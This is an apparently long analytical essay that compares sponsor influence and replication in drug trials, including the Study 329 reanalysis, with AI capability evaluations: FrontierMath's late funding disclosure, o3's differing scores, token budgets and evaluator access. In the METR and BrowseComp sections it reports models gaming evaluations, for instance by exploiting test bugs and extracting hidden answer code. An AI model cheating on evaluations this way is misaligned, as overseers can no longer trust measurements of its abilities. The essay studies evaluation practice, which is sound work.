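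Laboratory results on this question conflict. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or social norms reduced the harmful effects, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point is good because bias in a trial is more likely to come from many small judgments than from a deliberate lie.

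It is less clear how far these experiments apply to published research. An adviser can simply inflate a guess, but researchers who wanted to exaggerate a trial's results would have to misreport their data or select from it. Restrictions on selecting data are therefore important.

### Declaring outcomes in advance

Trial registration is meant to prevent researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. They enter the trial in a public registry before it begins and state which outcomes they will measure. A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and many major journals began refusing unregistered trials soon after 2001.

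Kaplan and Irvin analysed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all supported by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American public funder. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later had been registered in advance, and 2 of them (8%) showed such a benefit.

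Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. The later trials had not switched to tougher comparators, since about 60% of both groups used a placebo. Companies had not withdrawn either, and contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Most tellingly, 12 of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If the investigators had been free to choose their measure afterwards, about half the trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

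A change in what the trials measured might explain the fall in the share that found a benefit, but the paper doesn't test this. Many earlier trials used blood pressure, weight or artery width as the main outcome, and a drug can often improve these without preventing any deaths. The paper lists the main outcome of every trial, so readers can check. Among trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes and heart attacks, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, against 1 of the 21 later ones. Sorting the outcomes takes some judgment, but this fall is at least as steep as the one across all the trials.

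Still, this is a before-and-after comparison of a small number of trials, and other changes around 2000 could have contributed. Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less to add. NHLBI also became directly involved in running most of its large trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the decline.

These were also publicly funded trials, even if companies often contributed. They suggest that researchers will pick favourable outcomes even when no manufacturer is in charge. Consistent with this, Cochrane reviewers did not find more selective reporting of outcomes in industry-sponsored studies. Registration may therefore reduce selective reporting in general without removing the sponsor's particular advantages, since a company can still register a trial with a weak comparator or an easy question. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical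 Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* gives some support for this. Among registered heart trials with known results, 30 of the 55 funded by industry met their main aim, against 7 of the 28 others.

Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will see its results. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that only 36% of the completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov from 2007 had posted results there, a notable improvement on earlier years.

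### Releasing the data from Study 329

Study 329 shows how outsiders can check a trial when they have the sponsor's records. The drugmaker SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, ran the trial in the 1990s to test its antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents with major depression. Researchers at 12 North American centres assigned 275 patients to paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. In 2001, Martin Keller and colleagues reported in a psychiatric journal that paroxetine was safe and effective for this group.

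According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents from a later court case showed that a writer at a medical communications firm had produced every draft of the article from a summary of the company's final report, with limited input from the named authors. The company then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

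In June 2013 a group of researchers who wanted to correct misreported trials asked GSK whether it would do so for Study 329. GSK did not offer to, and maintained that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". Seven outsiders took on the work and concluded in *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) that neither drug was effective and that both caused more harm than the placebo.

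They followed the company's own protocol, the plan it wrote before the trial. Its two main outcomes were the average fall in score on a depression scale from 0 to 52 and the share of patients whose score improved by a set amount. Scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo. Paroxetine therefore beat the placebo by 1.6 points, which chance could easily explain and which was less than the 4 points the protocol treated as large enough to matter to patients. About 67% of patients on paroxetine met the standard for improvement, compared with 55% on the placebo, and chance could explain that difference too.

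Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancy between these calculations and the company's final report. The 2001 article based its favourable conclusion on four other outcomes, none of which appeared in the protocol or its amendments. According to the company's report, these outcomes were part of an analysis plan that the company drew up about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury's team repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it.

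The numbers for harm did change. The table gives the patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in each account of the trial.

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's final report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The reanalysis counts one of the imipramine cases and one of the placebo cases as only possible. It also includes events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs, which accounts for part of the increase.

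Much of the rest depended on how side effects were labelled. The company's coding system classed suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". Keller and colleagues combined psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. This made the difference between paroxetine and the placebo seem smaller. They also reported only side effects that occurred in at least 5% of patients. A coder could record agitation as anxiety in one patient and nervousness in another, so a problem that affected more than 10% of patients could go unreported if no single label reached 5%.

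Anyone could have checked the efficacy results, because GSK had put the final report on its website. To check the harms, the reanalysts needed the case report forms, in which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. These correspond to the run records of an AI evaluation. GSK made the reanalysts submit an analysis plan and took five weeks to approve it. After long negotiations, GSK provided about 77,000 pages through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms the reanalysts examined.

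In practice, only one person could do this work at a time. Reviewing 93 of the 275 forms took about a thousand hours, and the team, which had no grant for the work, exchanged more than 250,000 words of email over two years. They chose the forms of patients who had left the trial early or were known to have become suicidal, so their count of unrecorded side effects can't be extended to the other patients.

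The reanalysts had interests of their own. David Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse company documents for a class action over this trial. These interests probably explain why they did so much unpaid work. They limited the influence of these interests by keeping to the company's protocol, coding the side effects without knowing which drug a patient had taken, and publishing their tables and program code. Some of their labels remain debatable, including those for three of the suicidal cases, but readers can now change them and recount.

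Other evidence gives little support to the 2001 article's claim of efficacy. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents* reports an analysis of trials in 5,260 young people that estimated a small benefit from paroxetine, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect or a worse outcome. Researchers are still dealing with the consequences of trials like the one in the 2001 article. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much older trials with poor data affect efficacy estimates for adolescents.

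Better access to the records could not fix the design of the trial. Patients on imipramine took an average of 206 mg a day, compared with 140 mg in six earlier adult trials that the company had submitted to regulators. About a third of the imipramine patients dropped out during the eight weeks because of side effects. Nobody can work out from the records how they would have done on a lower dose, so finding out would take a new trial.

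Of the remedies, only the release of results and records allowed others to redo the analysis. Posted results are useful even without patients' records. GSK has had to post the results of all the trials it sponsors online, and Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) used them in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* to analyse unpublished paroxetine trials together with published ones. The protocol for Study 329 fixed the main outcomes in advance, and without it the reanalysts could hardly have shown that the four favourable outcomes had been added. The funder's name could only have made readers wary. It would not have revealed the six suicidal or self-injuring patients on paroxetine whom the reanalysis counted and the 2001 article did not.

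Companies have accepted some of these remedies far more than others. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The full protocol was available for 359 of them and the statistical plan for 336. The study lists the data as available to others for 5 trials. For the other 404, the data were either unavailable or accessible by some other route.

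## FrontierMath, a benchmark whose sponsor was named late

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI models. It consists of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, announced it in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned the problems, but the first four versions of the paper introducing FrontierMath did not mention OpenAI. Epoch first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for the best earlier model.

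FrontierMath measures a capability and is not a safety evaluation, so a model that does well on it may still be harmless. The case is useful because it clearly shows a hidden commission, and because Epoch later ran its own test of o3 and got a much lower score.

A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short Python function. Software checks the answer and gives full marks or none.

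### What OpenAI paid for

OpenAI ordered 300 problems and supplied money and technical expertise, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owns the problems and has the solutions to most of them. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

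Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got an answer only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The paper's fifth version then acknowledged OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark" without specifying what that support was. Epoch did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

Those facts came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch who uses the name Meemi complained on the forum LessWrong in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing both the funder and its access to the problems. He also said that OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the material. When others urged him to get the promise in writing, one of the contributing mathematicians answered that a written promise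 would not be very reassuring, since it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it.

More than 60 mathematicians had written problems, for roughly $300 to $1,000 each, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*. They signed nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or type them into online editors, to prevent leaks. Many of them did not know that an AI company would get the solutions. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports Carina Hong's claim that six contributors did not know about OpenAI's exclusive access.

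The contract doesn't fully excuse the late disclosure. Epoch AI concedes that the agreement allowed it to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, without naming the company. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some of them, but not systematically.

### What critics inferred, and what the evidence shows

OpenAI had a reason to want a high score and had most of the answers, so people wondered whether it had cheated. The crudest way would have been to train o3 on the problems. Commenters on LessWrong were more worried about a subtler use, in which a developer runs each experimental version of a model on the benchmark and keeps whatever raises the score. A promise not to train on the material would not rule this out, because the developer can select a model for doing well on the problems without training any version on them.

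Nat McAleese of OpenAI publicly denied that the company had trained on FrontierMath data or used it to guide the development of o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed o3's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose answers OpenAI had never had.

Those held-out problems also caused confusion. Besiroglu wrote as if Epoch already had a set that OpenAI had not seen, but Glazer said that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch AI then explained that it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The main safeguard against cheating was therefore not yet in place when OpenAI announced its 25% score.

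Reactions varied. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wrote of the benchmark's "collapse" and described a secret payment that bought privileged access. Rute (2025), an AI researcher who disclosed his own conflicts of interest, thought people were assuming the situation was much worse than it was. He argued that the field had for years trusted OpenAI and Google when they said they tried not to train on other benchmarks, and he saw no reason to stop now.

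Epoch AI has since published results that bear on the question, though for later models. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and for those Epoch holds out. Tiers 1–3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a harder set that OpenAI also commissioned.

| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
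| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

In the easier tiers, the model did better on the problems OpenAI could see than on those held out, and in Tier 4 it did worse, but neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were among the 20 held out. If access made no difference, one would expect about three.

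This is mildly reassuring, but the test is weak. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a gap of up to about 15 percentage points could be due to chance, so OpenAI could have gained a modest advantage undetected. OpenAI also has the questions, though not the solutions, for those 53. It has neither for the held-out problems in Tier 4, so that comparison is cleaner, but it is even smaller. Neither comparison tests the December version of o3. In early 2025, a contributor commented on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that Epoch did not seem to have published any results for the held-out problems.

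The late disclosure did harm whether or not OpenAI cheated. Mathematicians who had not heard of OpenAI's involvement gave it their work unknowingly and could not ask why it wanted the problems. Several people on the forum thought that some would have refused. News coverage in November also gave the public the wrong idea by explaining that the problems were secret so that AI companies could not train on them. OpenAI was probably harmed too. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, acknowledged in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models.

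### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own results, in which the model solved about 10% of the problems (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch's test differed from the December one in at least four ways, but many people took its result as a sign that the December figure had been inflated.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch, April 2025 | What readers can check |
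|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | the one OpenAI demonstrated | the one it released | only the released version |
| Computing | "aggressive", amount unstated | a token limit for each problem | only Epoch's limit |
| Harness | internal to OpenAI | published prompt, tools and code | only Epoch's harness |
| Problem set | 180 problems | 290 problems | the size of each set, not the problems |

Wenda Zhou of OpenAI confirmed that the released model differed from the one in the demonstration, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. *Nobody’s Perfect* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, who said in December that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power used while it worked on its answers. Chen described the kind of setting but did not give an amount of computing power that others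 could use.

Epoch's settings were no more neutral than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit per problem tenfold, to one million, because models were increasingly exceeding it. The April test therefore probably allowed about 100,000 tokens per problem. A model still making progress on a problem when it reached that limit would have scored nothing for it.

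Readers can estimate how much the change of problems might matter. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the later set included all 180, and o3 failed all 110 additional problems, it would still have solved 45 of 290, or about 16%. The change of problems alone is therefore unlikely to explain a score of 10%. Nobody outside the two organisations can make a similar estimate for the model version, the computing or the harness. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests and can only list possible reasons for the difference.

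OpenAI reported that a smaller model, o3-mini, solved 32% of the problems when prompted to use Python, while Epoch's own test got 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports Glazer's explanation that OpenAI had let the model reason for drastically longer than ordinary users could. Longer reasoning may well account for much of the o3 gap too. Glazer also pointed out that OpenAI had announced two scores for o3 in December, one of 25% or more and the other of 10% or less. Epoch's result for o3 is close to the lower one. OpenAI did not explain how it had obtained each score.

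To test the result, readers needed the token budget, the harness and the run records from December. As with drug trials, knowing the sponsor's name did not help them do this. Other capability results have also changed when a second tester measured them, but here even the second tester could not see how the first had run the test.

Outsiders could not repeat either test, because the problems were secret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, describes a different test. He gave o3-mini problems from a Hungarian high school competition that requires proofs, and judged that it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grade student. As far as he knew, it could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. He used the ordinary chat interface and only a few attempts per problem, so he may have underestimated the model.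 Still, his experiment addressed whether a score on problems with short, checkable answers reveals much about a model's ability to write the proofs that mathematicians mostly care about, a question the dispute over 25% and 10% had passed over.

### What Epoch changed

In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. In June, Sevilla added that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them.

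Epoch AI seems to have kept to much of this. Its FrontierMath pages state that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, also discloses this funding. For a later benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* offers anyone the programs that check solutions, for a fee, and commits Epoch to giving no company exclusive access. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists large donations, including $70,000 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath.

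Epoch AI also discloses when a developer has paid for a test. xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and provided computing credits. Epoch states that it signed no nondisclosure agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. Its publication of a 2% score for Grok 4 on Tier 4 gives that statement some support. Epoch also reported that connection errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems, and that it generally marked these as wrong.

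These disclosures didn't change the original arrangement. OpenAI still owns the problems it commissioned, and when Epoch added Tier 4 in 2025, OpenAI again got exclusive access to more than half of it. Rival companies can only have Epoch test their models. Google did this with a mathematics system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers, while Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, but it had no token limit, so its score isn't directly comparable with those from Epoch's usual tests.

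### Errors in the problems

Errors in the problems were a more basic defect in the benchmark than its sponsorship. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch released a second version, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Both o3 scores come from the first version and are probably somewhat too low, because a model that solved a faulty problem correctly would often have received no credit.

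Secrecy made these errors harder to find. Epoch had kept 338 of the 350 problems private so they would stay out of training data, which meant outsiders could check only the other 12. One of those 12 made no sense as written. The former Olympiad medallist says it took him five minutes to notice, four months after Epoch had released the problem, and apparently nobody had reported it before.

In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It could correct the scores because it had the models' old answers and could still run the models. One fault was in the grading software, so Epoch regraded the existing answers, which raised the scores of five models or settings. The other was in the question itself, so Epoch had to give the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10%. Nobody has been able to make either kind of correction to the 25% score that OpenAI announced in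 December 2024.

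## Capability results that changed when others measured them

Nobody outside OpenAI could work out why o3's two FrontierMath scores differed so much. In other cases, people with the run records, or with a model and tasks they could run, found out how much a result depended on the measurement method. Some results changed by less than a percentage point, while one rose from almost the bottom of its scale to the top.

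### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which METR estimates that a model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

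In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same type of harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
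|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This can make the estimate too low, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task within the rules. Counting cheating as success probably makes the estimate too high, because real software projects seldom contain a hidden answer to copy.

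After dropping the cheating runs, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate puts almost no upper limit on what the model might be able to do.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Two of them lie far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, where the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the model's results. The lower two also depend on how well METR detected cheating, since any cheating it missed counts as legitimate success. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, but measuring the effect would require new runs.

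The roughly 24-fold spread made little difference to METR's conclusion. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the level that OpenAI's policy calls "Critical" for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but part of the evidence that replaced the failed outside measurement came from the developer.

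METR could make the three estimates because it had access to the model. OpenAI had let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which probably helped METR spot cheating. Anyone who wants to dispute how METR labelled a run would still need the run records. METR has released such records for other models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* used them to tabulate how 37 models did on seven research-engineering tasks. The table shows only success or failure, so readers can't see how close a failed attempt came.

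Cheating had already complicated METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. Smith reports that its time horizon was about 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure. A higher figure of about 13 hours apparently counted cheating as success. These figures are less reliable than METR's own post because Smith's article, on the website gentic.news, is labeled "AI-Generated" and relies on results shared by an observer. If the figures are right, counting cheating as success roughly doubled GPT-5.4's result, a much smaller effect than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

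### One attempt or several

Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research ability, based on one attempt by the model. The company later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72, almost five times as high.

If a model has probability *p* of passing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A 15% chance on one attempt becomes 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%, over eight. A model that fails a hard task once tends to fail it again, so real attempts are rarely independent and the gain is usually smaller.

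Whether a single-attempt or multiple-attempt score is more useful depends on how people would use the model. A programmer who can easily see which of several outputs works will get something close to the best of them, while someone who can't tell them apart may do no better than with a single attempt. When Stein-Perlman wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic reported results from single attempts on tasks of this kind. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that someone could probably improve a model with a 10% pass rate until it passed far more often.

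Recalculation can also leave a result almost unchanged. In March 2026, Anthropic improved its method of detecting cheating on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and found nine more answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached by unintended means. Anthropic marked them wrong without running the test again, which lowered the model's best single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives both scores and the reason for the change.

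Both companies could make these corrections because they had their own run records.

### What a larger budget changed

Changing the budget requires new runs. AISI examined its effect by raising the number of tokens that models could use in its tests.

One of AISI's tests is The Last Ones, a cyber range (simulated network) with 32 steps towards a final objective, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on the range by up to 59%. No model AISI tested could complete it without at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens could therefore have truthfully reported that no model finished.

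AISI's researchers also examined the effect of budgets outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. They compared scores at a typical published budget with scores at a larger one, and let the models submit answers up to a very high limit.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
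|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so the average gain is between one and two more problems solved, and it varied widely between models. The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the starting budget was already generous. The Decoder reports that success on software tasks rose by about 25% when AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference, so a tight budget doesn't explain every disappointing score.

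A low budget can also hide progress from one model to the next. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while later ones mostly kept improving. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so even that budget did not reveal their limits. AISI had reached a similar conclusion about budgets in earlier work with the company Irregular, described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

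AISI could run these tests because it had its own cyber tasks, public benchmarks and enough money for the computing. Anthropic supplied one of the models, Claude Mythos Preview, for evaluation. The developers' disclosures helped little, and gaps in published reports made the comparison harder. Evaluations using TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro typically gave their limits in hours or turns, so McFadyen and her colleagues had to estimate the equivalent token limits from their own runs.

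### Earlier retests of Meta's and Anthropic's results

The largest change came from a public test. In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, which included tasks that required a model to find and exploit flaws in short programs. Meta concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Meta had shown each model a whole program and required an answer in a fixed format that left no space for reasoning.

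Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta's test was unrealistically hard. They first repeated it, then let the models reason, run code and check their answers over several steps. The table shows the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on one of the two sets of tasks they used, where 1.00 is perfect.

| Set-up | 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
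| Meta's published result | 0.05 | – | – |
| Meta's set-up, repeated by Google | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Google's set-up, with reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repeating Meta's set-up first made it unlikely that a change in the model explained the difference. The reported rise from 5% to 100% combines two effects. Extra attempts alone raised the score only to 20%, while reasoning and tools raised it to 71% on a single attempt.

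The new set-up did not help every model or task this much. GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored only 0.04 on a single attempt. On the other set of tasks, which dealt with more advanced memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from Meta's published 0.16 to 0.76 over 20 attempts. But some of those tasks had an easy solution that Meta had not intended, and the score fell to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand removed it. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which told Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for a vulnerability in the program, also raised its score on the first set from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

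Glazunov and Brand needed no special access, because Meta had published its tests and GPT-4 Turbo was a commercial product. As Google researchers, they had a stake in the results because Google competes with both Meta and OpenAI, but anyone else could run Meta's tests too.

The other case involves RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a modified version of four of the tasks. A score of 0 matches a solution given to the model at the start, and 1 matches the standard of a human expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 0.24. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic got 0.21 from the model's predecessor, often called Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from it on these tasks. The difference between Anthropic's and METR's scores for the predecessor was therefore about ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

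Stein-Perlman took this as a sign that Anthropic's elicitation was poor. Anthropic had warned that "internal infrastructural differences" meant its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not describe them. Stein-Perlman does not say how many attempts or how much time METR allowed, and either could explain part of the gap. The comparison was possible because METR had its own result on the model and Anthropic named the four tasks it used.

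Anthropic did not say what score on these tasks would have worried it, so even a reader who trusts METR's 0.51 more than Anthropic's 0.21 can't tell whether the difference should have changed a safety decision. Stein-Perlman found the same omission at other companies. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI did not say what percentage would indicate a dangerous ability. Rerunning an evaluation can correct its score, but outsiders can't check the developer's conclusion unless they know how the developer reached it from the score.

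### Why outsiders often cannot repeat a test

Most of these retests used models that were already on sale. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test unreleased or withdrawn models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the access a developer can give into three levels, each of which includes the one before it.

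| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Its answers and written reasoning, including from versions without refusal training | General statements about the results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, and control over how the model picks its words | Detailed descriptions of the methods | At least 20 business days |
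| AL3 | The model's internal workings | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

AL1 lets evaluators run their own tests, but they would struggle to repeat the developer's test because they lack a detailed account of its methods. AL2 supplies that account, along with settings that affect how the deployed model runs. Only AL3 includes the transcripts needed for recalculation and the design of the developer's harness. Charnock and colleagues describe this level as experimental and beyond current practice. For checking results, it seems transcripts should be available at a lower level, since providing them takes less of the developer's time than weeks of supervised access, though the developer would first have to remove hazardous details.

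A company can give an evaluator more of one kind of access than another. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched AL1 in what METR could do with the model, but METR also received a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness.

Outside evaluators often get much less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and say that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Developers have reasons to keep the period short, since supervising outsiders takes staff time and a long evaluation can delay a release.

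Someone without an invitation has to wait for the commercial version. Its safeguards interfere with testing, and its usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable result. The released model may also differ from the one invited evaluators tested. AISI received two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. An outsider testing the older version could fail to reproduce that result even if AISI had made no mistake.

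Charnock and colleagues recognise that replication needs continued access to a model after a newer one replaces it, but none of their three access levels includes this. If Anthropic no longer offers Sonnet 3.6, for instance, nobody outside the company can rerun it to find out why it scored 0.21 in one place and 0.51 in another.

This problem doesn't arise when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can keep a copy. In 2025 METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement.

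### Whether a higher score reflects ordinary use

A developer could reasonably object that 100 million tokens and hundreds of permitted answers are far from how people use its product. Some evidence supports this. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model full credit if any of its submitted answers was right. When they counted only its first or last answer, which they concede is arguably closer to real use, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

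In half of their main runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, repeated submissions added 25 points to the score on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9 points without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't provide that feedback. This objection is weaker for hacking, because an intruder usually finds out whether an attempt has worked.

The tasks are also easier in some ways than real work. Glazunov and Brand point out that every program in Meta's tests contained a flaw, whereas much of a security researcher's job is finding the right place to look. Even after GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score, they thought models would have to improve substantially to make a meaningful difference to that job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who already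 knows the project, could do in two hours. An 11-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace an experienced engineer for 11 hours.

People who look for high scores may also have an interest in the result, since alarming findings attract attention. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind criticizes most papers on whether models scheme against their developers for interpreting "cherry-picked results". He was not talking about capability tests, but an outsider who tries many settings and reports only the most dramatic result makes the same mistake as a drug company that publishes only its successful trials.

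These objections are a reason not to present a high score as a forecast of everyday use. They are a much weaker defense for a developer that uses a low score to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because a determined attacker can supply the tools and extra attempts that the evaluator left out. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous, but says Meta was wrong to think its tests had ruled out danger.

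Evaluators can report results across a range of token budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, instead of choosing between a restrictive score and a generous one. Readers concerned about a well-funded hacking group could then look at the score with 100 million tokens, and those concerned about a lone amateur at the score with far fewer.

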